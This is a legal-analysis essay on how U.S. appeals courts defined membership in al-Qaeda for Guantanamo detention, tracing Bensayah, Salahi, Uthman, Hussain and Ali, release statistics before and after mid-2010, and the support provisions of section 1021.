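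The government claimed that all six had planned to travel to Afghanistan to fight, and that Bensayah was also a member of al-Qaeda and a travel facilitator, who arranged journeys for others. The only direct evidence about him was a classified report from an unnamed source, which carried a warning that it was not finally evaluated intelligence. Leon, who was also the trial judge in Al-Bihani's case, granted the other five men's petitions because he could not rely on the report's claims about them. He denied Bensayah's petition because he thought other evidence backed up the claims about him, and he held that Bensayah's plans amounted to "support".

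On appeal, the government dropped the theory it had won on and argued only that Bensayah was "part of" al-Qaeda. The reporter Charlie Savage, quoted by the blog emptywheel, wrote that officials were trying to avoid a hard question for as long as possible and "changed the subject" by asking courts to agree that men like Bensayah had performed functions that made them effectively part of the organization. The appeals court then had to explain what membership meant for a man who was arrested in Europe and whom nobody had seen with a weapon or in a camp.

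#### Why there is no complete list

Ginsburg began with al-Qaeda's organization. The official commission on the September 11 attacks had described an intelligence arm and committees for military affairs, finance, politics and media. But most details were unknown, and analysts thought the group "somewhat amorphous", perhaps more a coalition than a single structure. Ginsburg therefore considered it "impossible to provide an exhaustive list of criteria" for deciding who was part of it.

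A judge must decide each case separately, taking "a functional rather than a formal approach" and "focusing upon the actions of the individual in relation to the organization". Ginsburg followed *Awad* in holding that a man who operates within the formal command structure is certainly a member, but that someone can be a member without doing so. Other indicia (facts that suggest membership but do not define it) may show that someone was "sufficiently involved with the organization to be deemed part of it". Ginsburg added that "the purely independent conduct of a freelancer is not enough".

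Al-Qaeda's structure is obscure, which is a good reason not to make a man's place in it the test. But this does not quite explain why the court said so little about membership in general. A judge who knows almost nothing about a group's committees can still require, for example, that the group had accepted the man or that he had agreed to work for it. Ginsburg could have made either a minimum requirement while leaving the list of possible evidence open, but the only minimum he stated was the freelancer limit.

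The opinion also left room for other grounds of detention. Ginsburg wrote that the power under the AUMF extends "at the least" to people who are functionally part of a terrorist organization. JURIST's *DC Circuit rules detainees denied habeas must be ‘part of’ terrorist group* (2010) reported instead that the power "only extends" to such people.

#### Why the evidence did not corroborate the report

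The court's opinion in Bensayah contains the clearest statement of the functional test. Although the court defined membership broadly, it ruled for Bensayah because the government's evidence was too weak.

Leon had found the classified report unreliable on its own because he was unsure who the source was and how the source had got the information. Ginsburg accepted that other evidence can corroborate such a report. He rejected Bensayah's argument that two pieces of evidence, each unreliable alone, can never corroborate each other. If two doubtful informants tell the same detailed story without a chance to compare notes, the best explanation may be that it is true. Much the same reasoning applied in *Awad* to al Joudi's names and the camp's list. But the supporting evidence has to make the particular claim more likely, and Ginsburg found that none of the three kinds Leon had relied on did.

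Leon had found that Bensayah was linked to a senior al-Qaeda operative and facilitator. By the time of the appeal, the government no longer relied on much of its evidence about who that man was. Ginsburg assumed that the man was connected to al-Qaeda, but found that the government had no direct evidence that Bensayah had communicated with any al-Qaeda member, let alone to arrange anyone's travel.

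The report had also failed the one check the court could make. It named people whose travel Bensayah was supposedly planning to arrange, and Leon had found that the record did not support those allegations. It is odd to trust what the source says about Bensayah after rejecting what he says about the travellers.

Bensayah admitted using several travel documents, some in an assumed name, but said he did so to avoid being sent back to Algeria, where he feared persecution. He also submitted declarations that merely having and using false papers proves neither involvement in terrorism nor arranging travel for other people. The government did not rebut the declarations, and Ginsburg agreed with them.

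Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. Suppose a judge puts the chance that Bensayah was a facilitator at 30 per cent before hearing about the passports. Suppose also that 90 per cent of al-Qaeda's facilitators use false papers, but so do 60 per cent of men with Bensayah's history who are only trying to avoid deportation. The passports are then one and a half times as likely if he was a facilitator as if he was not. They raise the odds from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of about 39 per cent, which is still short of the government's burden. If only 5 per cent of the men avoiding deportation used false papers, the passports would raise the probability to almost 89 per cent. The value of the evidence depends heavily on how common false passports are among people who have nothing to do with al-Qaeda, and the only explanation before the court for Bensayah's own papers was an ordinary one.

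Leon had found "serious questions" about where Bensayah was in the early 1990s. Ginsburg replied that these at most damaged Bensayah's credibility. No account of his whereabouts in those years tied him to al-Qaeda or suggested that he had arranged anyone's travel, and the government's claim concerned 2001. If he lied about the early 1990s, a judge would have reason to discount his denials but would still need evidence against him.

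Ginsburg found the three kinds of evidence insufficient even together. He sent the case back to Leon and barred him from relying on the report unless the government found new corroboration. This was a considerable victory for Bensayah, although it did not free him. Because the evidence fell short, the court never had to apply its own test to proven facts. If the government had shown that Bensayah was arranging travel for al-Qaeda's recruits, the court would have had to decide how much of that work made him a member, and whether it mattered who had asked him to do it.

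### The test and what it leaves undefined

Taken together, *Awad* and *Bensayah* give the following test for whether a man was "part of" al-Qaeda:

1. The government must show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that he was functionally part of the organization.
2. The judge decides this case by case from his actions in relation to the organization, and the government does not need formal proof such as an oath.
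3. Operating within the command structure is sufficient but not necessary.
4. Other indicia are enough if they show that he was "sufficiently involved" to count as part of the organization.
5. Purely independent conduct is not enough, and, as the government conceded in *Awad*, neither is an intention to fight.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth point. To say that someone is part of a group if he is sufficiently involved to count as part of it is close to circular. A judge learns from this that involvement comes in degrees and must pass some threshold, but not where the threshold is. A later trial court opinion, *Hentif v. Bush*, quotes the appeals court's admission that it had "yet to delineate the precise contours" of the detention standard.

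The preponderance rule sets how sure a judge must be of what a man did, so it does not settle how much he must have done to count as part of al-Qaeda.

The formula also leaves open whether the group must accept the man. Ginsburg told judges to focus on the individual's actions, but in both cases the government won, there was also evidence of the group's actions. The brigade gave Al-Bihani a weapon and orders. Sentelle wrote that the fighters in the hospital had treated Awad "as one of their own". People do not usually become part of an organization by their own decision alone, and a man who fights near al-Qaeda after its commanders have turned him away looks more like an admirer than a member. The freelancer limit may be meant to capture this, but Ginsburg did not explain it.

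Leaving so much open is defensible. If the court had published a list of qualifying acts, it would have had to guess at a secretive group's practices from three very different cases, and al-Qaeda could have told its people to avoid whatever was on the list. Courts often define a standard gradually by deciding cases. But this approach disadvantages detainees whose cases come early, because they and their lawyers have to argue about a threshold that no court has yet set.

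#### An invented case: the forger

Suppose a forger in Istanbul sells false passports to anyone who can pay. Over two years an al-Qaeda courier buys thirty of them. The forger knows who the courier works for and doesn't care. He takes no orders from al-Qaeda, and most of his customers are smugglers and migrants.

He is not a member under the command structure test. The functional test probably gives the same answer, because he runs his own business and treats al-Qaeda as a customer, which makes him a clear example of a freelancer. But the government would emphasize the word "purely" in Ginsburg's limit. Thirty passports are very useful to a group that needs to move people across borders, and he has done far more for al-Qaeda than Al-Bihani did for the brigade by cooking, if usefulness is the only measure.

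Now suppose he starts keeping blank passports in reserve for the courier, turns away other customers when al-Qaeda is busy, and delivers the documents to a safehouse, all without being ordered to. At some point he stops being an outside supplier and becomes part of the group. I would put that point where he begins to arrange his work around the group's needs, but Ginsburg's formula does not require a judge to put it there.

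#### An invented case: the unwilling lookout

Suppose a shopkeeper with a broken hip is already in bed on the second floor of Mirwais Hospital when the fighters arrive. He has never wanted to fight anyone. For two weeks he watches a window at night and warns the fighters when soldiers approach, because men with grenades have told him to.

Oddly, the command structure test is harsher here if a judge applies it literally. The shopkeeper "receives and executes orders", he knows whose orders they are, and Bates did not mention threats in his formula. Under the functional test, a judge can consider that the shopkeeper was afraid, was there by accident and had no earlier connection to al-Qaeda, and a sensible judge would release him.

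The government could reply that armies hold conscripts as prisoners of war even though many of them never wanted to fight. But a conscript belongs to an army because he was enlisted, whether or not he wanted to be. The shopkeeper never enlisted, so the only evidence that he belongs to the group is what he did, and that evidence is weak because he acted at gunpoint.

Proving the threats would be harder. The men who made them would be dead by the time the case reached court, and the judge might have only the shopkeeper's word for what happened behind the barricade, along with a captured fighter's statement that he had kept watch.

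## How much conduct is enough: the test in later rulings

After *Bensayah*, trial judges had to decide whether a detainee was "sufficiently involved" with al-Qaeda, but they had few earlier cases to show how much involvement was enough. Between November 2010 and December 2013, the appeals court applied this test to Salahi and Uthman, whom trial judges had ordered released, and to a series of men who had lost at trial. The appeals judges explained at length what counts as evidence of membership, but did much less to settle how much evidence the government needs.

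### Salahi's oath

The government's clearest evidence against Salahi was the oath of loyalty he swore to al-Qaeda in March 1991. It argued that a man who has sworn such an oath should have to prove that he later left the group, citing O'Connor's remarks about rebuttal in *Hamdi*. Judge David Tatel (2010), writing for the appeals court in *Salahi v. Obama*, rejected the argument. The government accepted that Salahi's detention was lawful only if he was part of al-Qaeda when he was captured. To shift the burden, the court would therefore have had to presume that a membership begun in 1991 lasted until November 2001.

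Tatel thought such a presumption might be fair for someone who swore loyalty on 12 September 2001 and was taken into American custody soon afterwards. But Salahi swore his oath in March 1991, when al-Qaeda and the United States both wanted to bring down Afghanistan's communist government. Bin Laden issued his first fatwa, or religious ruling, against American forces in 1992, the year Salahi said he broke with the group. The oath still counted as evidence, but it was too old, and al-Qaeda had changed too much, for it to shift the burden of proof to Salahi.

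In Tatel's view, Robertson was wrong to treat the lack of orders as decisive, but Tatel did not rule out orders as evidence. Awad had joined men who were fighting, whereas the government accused Salahi of recruiting, hosting al-Qaeda's leaders and transferring money, all of which a sympathizer could do on his own initiative. In such a case, Tatel wrote, whether al-Qaeda had ordered the services "may well be relevant" to whether the man was a member or a freelancer. So orders, which *Awad* had seemed to make irrelevant, can matter when a man's help is far from any fighting.

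Tatel sent the case back for more fact-finding, and his questions suggest what he thought could make a helper a member. He asked whether Salahi had a "tacit understanding" with al-Qaeda's operatives that he would refer recruits to them, and whether they had asked him to work on the group's telecommunications. Both questions concern an arrangement between Salahi and the group. Tatel also asked whether a judge could infer from Salahi's many ties to operatives that he had remained a trusted member.

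Tatel also warned against weighing facts one at a time. Robertson had called some of Salahi's contacts too brief and shallow to justify detention on their own, but Tatel replied that they still made membership more likely. Robertson had also written that the government feared Salahi might "renew his oath". Tatel suggested that a man who had kept helping al-Qaeda might never have needed to renew it.

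That is possible, but the argument can easily become circular. Salahi's later help shows that he was keeping his oath only if he helped as a member, and the oath is much of the reason to think he did. The tacit understanding Tatel asked about would avoid this circularity, because it would be evidence of an arrangement at the time of the help.

### Proof of leaving

Membership could be presumed to continue for a few months, though not for ten years. Pakistani authorities captured Mashour Alsabri, a Yemeni, in early 2002, some months after he had left the Taliban's front line. In the D.C. Circuit's *Alsabri v. Obama* (2012), Judge Merrick Garland upheld the finding that he was still a member. Alsabri had no evidence that he had contacts in Afghanistan outside the Taliban and al-Qaeda, had tried to find work, or had done anything else inconsistent with membership.

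Formally, the government still has to prove that a man was a member when it captured him. In practice, once it proves that he belonged recently, he loses unless he can show that he left. This inference is reasonable, because most people who belong to an army in October still belong to it in January. It is harder to say what a man should do to leave a group that has no formal discharge. Suppose a recruit trains at al-Farouq in the spring of 2001, quarrels with his instructors and goes to Karachi, where he works in a bakery until the police arrest him the following February. His job is the sort of evidence Garland looked for. If he had stayed with a cousin and not worked, he would have left al-Qaeda just as completely but would not have that evidence.

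The appeals court had gone further in *Al-Adahi v. Obama* (July 2010), noting that a detainee whom al-Qaeda had expelled had never "affirmatively disassociated himself" from the group. This seems wrong, because if a group's acceptance helps make someone a member, expelling him should count heavily against his still being one, even if he would have preferred to stay.

### Uthman's seven facts

Kennedy had found five facts consistent with Uthman's membership but no proof that he took orders. In *Uthman v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit reversed his ruling without relying on the allegations he had rejected, such as the claim that Uthman was a bodyguard for bin Laden. Judge Brett Kavanaugh considered seven facts together and commented on each.

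| What the court counted | How Kavanaugh weighed it |
|---|---|
| Capture near Tora Bora on 15 December 2001, during the battle | It "suggests that he was affiliated with al Qaeda", since few if any non-combatants were in the area |
| Two bin Laden bodyguards and a Taliban fighter in his small group | "Highly significant", given the place and the date |
| Study at a school in Yemen where al-Qaeda recruited | "Perhaps not alone of great significance" |
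| Travel by a route that al-Qaeda's recruits used | Made it "somewhat more likely" that he was a recruit |
| A false sworn statement about who paid for the journey | False excuses are "often strong evidence" |
| A sighting at an al-Qaeda guesthouse | Earlier cases had called a stay at one "powerful" and even "overwhelming" evidence |
| An account of his travels that depended on several coincidences | It "at best strains credulity" |

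The school and the route would not have been enough alone, and Kavanaugh came close to saying so. The lie about money would surely not have been enough either, since people lie about money for many reasons. An unbelievable story is suspicious only if there is already something to explain. The guesthouse is the only fact Kavanaugh described as if it might nearly have been enough, but the evidence was only that someone had seen Uthman there. Kavanaugh inferred that Uthman had stayed there from the lack of another explanation and from his missing passport, since guests at these houses handed theirs in.

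The place of Uthman's capture and the men he was with were much stronger evidence, especially together. He said he had been teaching the Koran in Kabul, though he could not name any students. When the city fell, he went south into the mountains instead of taking the direct road east to Pakistan, and he said he happened to meet men he knew from school near Tora Bora. Those men were the bodyguards and the Taliban fighter. It is much easier to believe that he was travelling with his own side than that he met them by chance.

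But none of the seven facts is something Uthman did for al-Qaeda. Ginsburg had told judges to focus on a man's "actions" in relation to the organization, which sounds like a test of whether he had done enough to belong. Kavanaugh in effect asked whether Uthman probably did belong, and he could answer that without deciding what belonging requires. In this kind of case, judges use the functional test to weigh evidence of membership, without defining the threshold that *Bensayah* left open.

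Kavanaugh added in a footnote that this evidence was sufficient, but that he did not mean to imply all of it was necessary. Garland wrote the same in *Alsabri*, and Kavanaugh repeated it in 2013. Such rulings help the government because a later detainee with the same facts against him will lose. They don't establish how much less evidence would still be enough, so they are of little use to a detainee with fewer facts against him.

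### Hussain's rifle

Abdul al Qader Ahmed Hussain left Yemen as a teenager in 1999 and moved back and forth between Pakistan and Afghanistan. From November 2000 he lived with three Taliban guards for ten months north of Kabul, near the front line between the Taliban and the Northern Alliance. The guards gave him an AK-47 and taught him to use it. He fled to Pakistan after the September 11 attacks and was captured in Faisalabad in March 2002.

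In the D.C. Circuit's *Hussain v. Obama* (2013), Judge Thomas Griffith upheld Hussain's detention. He wrote that the court had "adopted no categorical rules" for deciding who is part of an enemy group, and compared the evidence to the "duck test", which holds that something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck. Hussain said he had a rifle for protection from thieves and wild animals, but Griffith found the government's explanation far more plausible.

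Griffith also relied on three weaker facts. Hussain had twice spent about three months in Pakistani mosques run by Jama'at al-Tablighi, a missionary organization that the court regarded as closely aligned with al-Qaeda. Griffith accepted that these stays would not be enough alone. As with Bensayah's passports, the weight of this evidence depends on how many innocent people did the same, and Griffith gave no figure. Hussain had also told changing stories about why he went to Pakistan, and he had taken no "concrete, affirmative steps to dissociate" himself from the Taliban in the six months before his capture.

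The court relied mainly on Hussain's rifle and his presence near the front line, and it accepted much less evidence than it had in *Al-Bihani*. Al-Bihani had cooked for his brigade, retreated with it and surrendered on its orders, whereas the government did not prove that Hussain had performed any service. Citing *Al-Bihani*, Griffith wrote that accepting the rifle while living among Taliban soldiers near the battle lines "alone demonstrates loyalty to a shared cause". But loyalty to a cause is a state of mind that mere sympathizers share, and both the command structure test and the functional test were meant to exclude them. The better argument for the result is that fighters near a front line don't usually arm and train a stranger for no reason, so the rifle is evidence that the Taliban had accepted Hussain.

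Judge Harry Edwards thought Hussain's petition should succeed and concurred only because precedent bound him. He accused his own court of reciting the preponderance standard "while in fact requiring nothing more than substantial evidence". That test, from administrative law, requires only that a reasonable mind might accept the evidence as adequate. Edwards also thought the majority had shifted the burden of proof, because Hussain lost partly for failing to give a coherent account of himself. He asked whether it was surprising that someone recalling his teenage years should sound unbelievable.

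Edwards's criticism partly misses the majority's opinion, because he said the only real question was whether Hussain had "aided" the people who carried out terrorist attacks. That leaves out membership, which the court had long treated as enough and which Congress had written into a statute in December 2011. Some of the leniency he noticed also comes from the standard of review on appeal. When Griffith wrote that the trial judge had "permissibly rejected" Hussain's explanation of the rifle, he was reviewing for clear error, which is meant to be a lenient standard.

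The charge about the standard of proof is harder to dismiss, because a judge who approved of the practice described it in much the same way. Laurence Silberman, concurring in the D.C. Circuit's *Esmail v. Obama* (2011), wrote that judges could not help being conscious of the "infinitely greater downside risk" of releasing a detainee likely to return to terrorism. He doubted that any of his colleagues would free a man they thought "somewhat likely" to be an al-Qaeda adherent, and he considered the preponderance standard unnecessary and unrealistic in these cases. Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* (2011) had also found that the judges' apparent consensus on that standard "weakens on closer inspection".

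### Eighteen days in Faisalabad

In March 2002 American and Pakistani forces raided a four-bedroom house in Faisalabad and captured Abu Zubaydah, who had run training camps in Afghanistan and led a force of his own. They also took Abdul Razak Ali, an Algerian who had been living there for about 18 days. Ali argued that holding him for being there was "guilt by guesthouse", and said he had mistaken the house for a public guesthouse.

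In the D.C. Circuit's *Abdul Ali v. Barack Obama* (2013), Ali objected to inferring a man's affiliation from where he had been. Kavanaugh gave two answers. The first was that detention is not a finding of guilt, since its purpose is to keep enemies off the battlefield. This is true, but it does not meet the objection, because the strength of the inference does not depend on what happens to the man afterwards.

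The second answer was better. Courts nearly always have to judge membership from circumstantial evidence, "such as that individual's personal associations". Kavanaugh also said he did not need to decide whether a stay at a guesthouse would be enough without more, because he counted six further facts. Four of them concern the house:

- Ali's housemates were Zubaydah and about ten senior leaders of his force.
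- He stayed for about 18 days, long enough to notice the danger and leave, and long enough for the leaders to eject a stranger.
- The house contained al-Qaeda literature, electrical components and a device of a kind used to assemble remote-controlled bombs.
- Ali took English lessons there, and Zubaydah's force taught English to help its members operate in English-speaking areas.

The fifth fact was that Ali had gone to Afghanistan after September 11 to fight American and allied forces. The trial judge found that he had told an FBI agent this, though Ali denied it and pointed out that the agent's notes named the wrong guesthouse. The last fact was that for more than two years he had claimed to be a Libyan called Abdul Razzaq. Bensayah had said he used false papers because he feared being sent back to Algeria, but Ali gave no such reason and said he had nothing else in his past to hide.

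Edwards again concurred reluctantly. This time he wrote that the majority relied on a "personal associations" test that went well beyond the AUMF and the 2011 statute, and that Ali's "principal sin" was living in a guesthouse for about 18 days.

Kavanaugh's opinion mentions "personal associations" only as an example of circumstantial evidence and does not announce any such test. Edwards also understated the evidence against Ali. He quoted the majority's summary of the facts but stopped before the two years of lying, and he quoted the finding that Ali had gone to Afghanistan to fight but gave it no weight.

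Edwards is largely right, though, about what supports the result. Without the facts about the house, the government's evidence is a false name and Ali's intention to fight, and it had conceded in *Awad* that such an intention is not enough. Kavanaugh called Ali's presence in the house "the central fact". He also cited a diary by one of Zubaydah's associates that the court had earlier called a "veritable membership list", but he used it to show who Ali's housemates were and never wrote that Ali's name was on it.

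In Ali's case, the company he kept had become the main evidence of membership, though it had not replaced the definition. How much of a problem this is depends on how selective the company was. A leader planning attacks has good reason to keep strangers out of a small house, so Ali's 18-day stay suggests that the leader trusted him. Hussain's months in a mosque suggest much less, because mosques usually let people in without checking who they work for.

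### The vagueness objection

The critics' complaint about a test with no fixed list of criteria can be put as four premises:

1. A fair standard for imprisoning someone tells people beforehand what conduct to avoid, and tells a prisoner afterwards what he has to disprove.
2. The functional test requires no particular act and rules out only independent conduct and bare intention.
3. Any fact that makes membership a little more likely therefore counts, and enough such facts can justify detention although each is weak.
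4. A prisoner who explains one of the facts still faces the others, and if the court disbelieves his explanation it counts as a further fact against him.

If these are right, the test gives no notice, lets weak facts accumulate and leaves the detainee nothing definite to rebut.

The complaint about notice is the weakest part. Nobody needs a list of criteria to know that moving in with Abu Zubaydah's lieutenants is dangerous, and an actual member presumably knows he is one. The complaint is stronger for someone who stays in a missionary mosque or takes the usual road from Quetta to Kandahar without knowing that a court will later count it against him.

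Judges may in principle add up pieces of evidence that are too weak to prove a point separately. Kavanaugh cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Bourjaily v. United States*, a 1987 drug conspiracy case, for this principle, and judges on his and Garland's court also apply it outside terrorism cases. But judges who do this risk counting the same thing several times. Suppose a judge considers a man 20 per cent likely to be a member, then learns four facts that are each one and a half times as likely to be true if he is. If the facts are independent, they multiply the odds by about five and raise the probability to 56 per cent, which is enough to hold him. If all four are true because he followed some devout school friends abroad, they are closer to one fact, and the probability rises only to about 27 per cent. In *Uthman*, the school appears as evidence in its own right, as the link to Uthman's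 companions, and again in the list of coincidences. The evidence in that case was strong enough even allowing for some double counting, but judges who weigh everything together rarely explain how they avoid it.

The last and most serious premise is that a false or incredible explanation is evidence of membership, which the court accepted in all three cases, Uthman's, Hussain's and Ali's. A member has reason to lie, but so does a prisoner who fears being handed to another government or thinks the truth sounds bad. Under an open test, detainees can still win by attacking the government's sources, as Bensayah did, but not by showing that a required element is missing, because the test has no required elements apart from the two exclusions.

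Defenders of the test reply that a secret group issues no membership records, so a court that insisted on a fixed list would mostly free members who hid their ties well. Al-Qaeda did keep records, though the government could not expect to find them for every man. In Alsabri's case it had what appeared to be his application to an al-Qaeda training camp, which gave "Jihad" as his plan after training. It also had class rosters and a list of "arriving brothers" with his alias on it. Alsabri had asked one of bin Laden's lieutenants for permission to go to the front. The lieutenant refused at first because Alsabri had no weapons training but agreed months later, and Garland treated the permission as proof that Alsabri was not a freelancer. A court could ask for some sign that the group had accepted the detainee, such as a leader's permission, an issued weapon or a place in a guarded house, without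 requiring membership records. Uthman, Hussain and Ali would probably still have lost under that requirement, but they would have known what to contest.

The other reply is that judges are good at this kind of work. Human Rights First's *Habeas Works* argues that courts have historically developed their own rules of evidence and procedure, and that trial judges were well suited to do so for Guantanamo because they apply the law to complicated facts. *Cleaning Up “the Mess”* (2013), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, defends the appeals court on the burden of proof and blames the Supreme Court and Congress for leaving it to invent the rules. Both points are fair, but case-by-case lawmaking is supposed to produce firmer rules as the cases accumulate, and three years after *Bensayah* the firmest ones concerned evidence the government could use. Training at an al-Qaeda camp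 was "compelling", a stay in a guesthouse "powerful", and a false story "often strong evidence".

### The counts before and after mid-2010

Detainees won most of the early cases but almost none of the later ones. *No Hearing Habeas* (Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues, 2012), a study from Seton Hall University's law school, counted the published trial court decisions on 46 detainees. It excluded the Uighurs, members of a Muslim minority from China, because the government had conceded their cases and the judges had no facts to find. On 13 July 2010, in *Al-Adahi*, the appeals court reversed a detainee's victory for the first time. Before that date, trial judges granted 20 of 34 petitions, or 59 per cent. Afterwards they granted one of 12, and the appeals court later vacated that one. Denbeaux represented Guantanamo detainees and Hafetz was one of Salahi's lawyers, so they were not neutral, but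 the study lists the name, date and result of every case.

Those dates make it possible to repeat the count from other starting points:

| Dividing date | Granted and denied before | Granted and denied after |
|---|---|---|
| *Al-Bihani*, 5 January 2010 | 15 and 9 | 6 and 16 |
| *Awad*, 2 June, or *Bensayah*, 28 June 2010 | 19 and 14 | 2 and 11 |
| *Al-Adahi*, 13 July 2010 | 20 and 14 | 1 and 11 |

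The last two rows differ by only one case, so the counts cannot show whether the new membership test or the new approach to evidence caused the fall. The court decided *Awad*, *Bensayah* and *Al-Adahi* within six weeks of one another. In *Al-Adahi*, it told trial judges to weigh the evidence as a whole and to give great weight to guesthouse stays. Judges who ruled after *Al-Adahi* had to follow all three decisions.

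Denbeaux and colleagues also looked at four common allegations: hostile acts, guesthouses, training camps and travel routes. Trial judges rejected 40 per cent of these before *Al-Adahi* and 14 per cent after it. This suggests that judges were handling evidence differently, because the definition of membership has no bearing on whether a man stayed in a certain house. The inference is weak, however, because the later figure rests on 29 allegations, and the share of allegations that judges did not address rose more (from 12 to 27 per cent) than the share they accepted (from 48 to 59 per cent). A judge who already has enough to deny a petition can leave the remaining allegations undecided, and a broader membership test would make that happen more often.

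The appeals court's decision in *Latif v. Obama* cannot explain these numbers, because it came on 14 October 2011, two days after the last of the 12 trial rulings. The study cites the decision as another cause because it required trial judges to presume that the government's interrogation reports were accurate.

The mix of cases changed too. Five of the early grants came on one day, when Leon freed the men arrested with Bensayah because the case against them rested on a single report that he could not rely on. The success rate was already falling before any of the three decisions of mid-2010: detainees won 12 of the first 17 cases and 8 of the next 17. With so few cases, the drop could be chance, or the government's weaker cases may have come up first. Brookings also noted that judges differed markedly in how much weight they gave to hearsay, and worried that the result might depend a great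 deal on who was presiding.

Denbeaux and colleagues concluded that the appeals court had made judicial review of these detentions essentially meaningless. Wittes (2012), in *Comments on the New Seton Hall Report*, agreed that the court had changed how the trial judges worked. He thought this was obvious from the opinions and an ordinary part of an appeals court's job, and he had already written with Chesney and Reynolds that the court's interventions had "reoriented the lower court" across a range of areas. But he denied that fewer detainee victories proved the court wrong, since perhaps many of the detainees were more likely than not part of enemy forces. He is right that the counts cannot settle this. They show that trial judges became much less willing to release people, but nobody has an independent list of al-Qaeda's members to check whether the judges made more mistakes before July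 2010 or after.

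## Supporters, associated forces and groups that harboured al-Qaeda

In the cases of Uthman, Hussain and Ali, the judges asked whether each man belonged to an enemy group. The government can also argue that a man helped al-Qaeda without joining it, that he belonged to an "associated force" (a different group that fights on al-Qaeda's side), or that his group harboured al-Qaeda, because the AUMF allows force against organizations that did. In *Al-Bihani*, Brown used all three arguments to uphold the detention of a cook.

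### The argument from military trials

By the time Brown ruled, several trial judges had rejected support as a ground for detention. At a hearing in April 2009, Bates asked the government's lawyers what basis the idea had in the laws of war. They first pointed to co-belligerency, the rule for when a neutral state has joined someone else's war. Bates replied that this rule concerns states and armed groups and could not plausibly cover individuals. After asking several more times, he concluded that the government had no better answer and had imported the idea from criminal law. Bates issued his opinion in May, and Lamberth adopted it later that month in a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2009). In the same court's *Anam v. Bush* (2009), another judge counted at least three colleagues who had done so.

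Brown found a basis for support in acts of Congress instead. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The AUMF authorizes "necessary and appropriate force", which under *Hamdi* includes detention.
2. The Military Commissions Acts of 2006 and 2009 list the people whom the military may try before its own courts, called commissions. Both lists include people who "purposefully and materially supported hostilities" against the United States or those fighting on its side.
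3. The power to detain must reach at least everyone whom the military may try.
4. The government may therefore detain people who purposefully and materially support the enemy's forces, even if they don't belong to them.

Al-Bihani claimed that he was in effect a civilian contractor. Brown wrote that even if he was, cooking for a fighting force and carrying arms counted as material support. She admitted that the outer limits of such support were "not readily identifiable" but thought his work was clearly inside them.

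One objection is that the statutes came too late, since Al-Bihani had been in American custody for more than four years when Congress passed the first of them in 2006. Brown treated that act as guidance about whom the AUMF covers, but it is weak evidence, because the Congress of 2006 could not settle what an earlier Congress had meant in 2001. She could instead have argued that the statutes expanded the power to detain from then on. Their dates would then matter less than in a criminal case. A court may not convict a man under a law passed after he acted, but a habeas judge asks whether the government may hold him now, and the government says it is holding him to keep him out of the war. This argument also has a weakness, because the provisions Brown quotes authorize trials and do not mention detention without trial.

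The more serious objection is that a rule about who may be tried does not settle who may be detained. A government that may try someone may surely hold him for the trial, but it does not follow that it may hold him for the length of a war without trying him. A commission would also have to convict a supporter of a crime, whereas a habeas judge need only find it more likely than not that he gave the support.

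The best defence of Brown's third step is the wording of the 2006 act. Congress called the people covered by the act "unlawful enemy combatants", and the government and O'Connor had used "enemy combatant" for people the army could hold. If Congress classed purposeful supporters as enemy combatants, it arguably made them detainable as well as triable, so the power to detain them doesn't have to be derived from the power to try them. This argument is weaker for the 2009 act, in which Congress replaced the term with "unprivileged enemy belligerents".

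Even if the argument succeeds, it covers fewer people than the word "support" suggests. Both acts refer to supporting *hostilities*, and Brown's conclusion was about people who support enemy forces "in hostilities against U.S. Coalition partners". An armed cook at the front easily fits that description. Someone who pays for an al-Qaeda preacher's house in another country has helped the organization, but has much less clearly supported its fighting.

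### Why the government dropped support against Bensayah

Brown accepted support as a ground for detention while the government was abandoning it in Bensayah's case. Leon had held that Bensayah's plans to fight in Afghanistan and help others travel there amounted to support. Emptywheel's *Koh v. Johnson* (2010) quotes Charlie Savage's *New York Times* report that the Justice Department at first asked the appeals court to uphold that ruling. The administration had promised in March 2009 to respect the laws of war. Harper's' *Rift in Obama Counterterrorism Policy* (2010) reprints a passage in which Savage wrote that officials were still arguing over how to apply a body of law developed for conventional armies.

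*The Use of False Passports Does Not Make Someone an Al Qaeda* (emptywheel, 2010) reprints more of Savage's account, in which officials broadly agreed that the United States could hold al-Qaeda's members and nonmembers who took up positions alongside its forces and helped them. They disagreed about people who only gave support and were arrested far from the fighting, as Bensayah was by Bosnian police. Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer, argued in a long secret memo that the laws of war did not support the government's position in the case. Jeh Johnson, his counterpart at the Pentagon, responded with his own secret memo, in which he argued for a more flexible reading. The dispute also drew in career officials at the Justice Department and political appointees in national security posts, according to UPI's (2010) summary of the *Times* report.

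In September 2009, when the appeals court heard Bensayah's case, Koh and Johnson debated before a group of officials whether the government could detain mere supporters captured far from enemy forces. David Barron, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, was supposed to decide who was right. Days later he circulated a draft stating that his office had found no precedent for such detention but was not ready to reach a definite conclusion. With no agreed answer, the lawyers changed their theory and called men like Bensayah part of al-Qaeda.

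The government was sensible to stop defending support as a ground for detention in Bensayah's case, since it would have been asking for a ruling on a theory for which its own lawyers had found no precedent. But it then had to argue that someone who arranged travel for al-Qaeda was a member, and "part of" had to cover both men who belonged to the group and men who did not belong but were very useful to it.

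The government's 2009 memorandum and Bates had both accepted that substantial help could show membership, so Bates expected that rejecting support as a separate ground for detention would make little difference in particular cases. This may partly explain why Ginsburg used a phrase as loose as "sufficiently involved". If he had required proof that al-Qaeda had accepted a man as a member, the government would have had no ground left to detain a helper whom the group used but never accepted.

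Savage thought that Ginsburg's ruling rested more on doubts about the evidence than on the change of theory, and the opinion supports him. The evidence that Bensayah had arranged anyone's travel was too weak to prove either that he was part of al-Qaeda or that he had supported it, so the change of theory did not decide the appeal.

### Section 1021 and Al-Hela

In December 2011 Congress wrote support into a statute, section 1021 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012. The part that covers members and supporters has three elements:

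- **The people covered.** The military may detain anyone who "was a part of or substantially supported al-Qaeda, the Taliban, or associated forces".
- **The forces in question.** They must be "engaged in hostilities against the United States or its coalition partners".
- **The examples.** After the word "including", Congress listed anyone who "has committed a belligerent act" or "directly supported such hostilities" in aid of the enemy.

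The government may hold these people "without trial until the end of the hostilities" that the AUMF authorized. Congress took most of the wording from the government's 2009 memorandum. It adopted neither Bates's rejection of support as an independent ground for detention nor Walton's reading, which counted only members of the enemy's armed forces as supporters.

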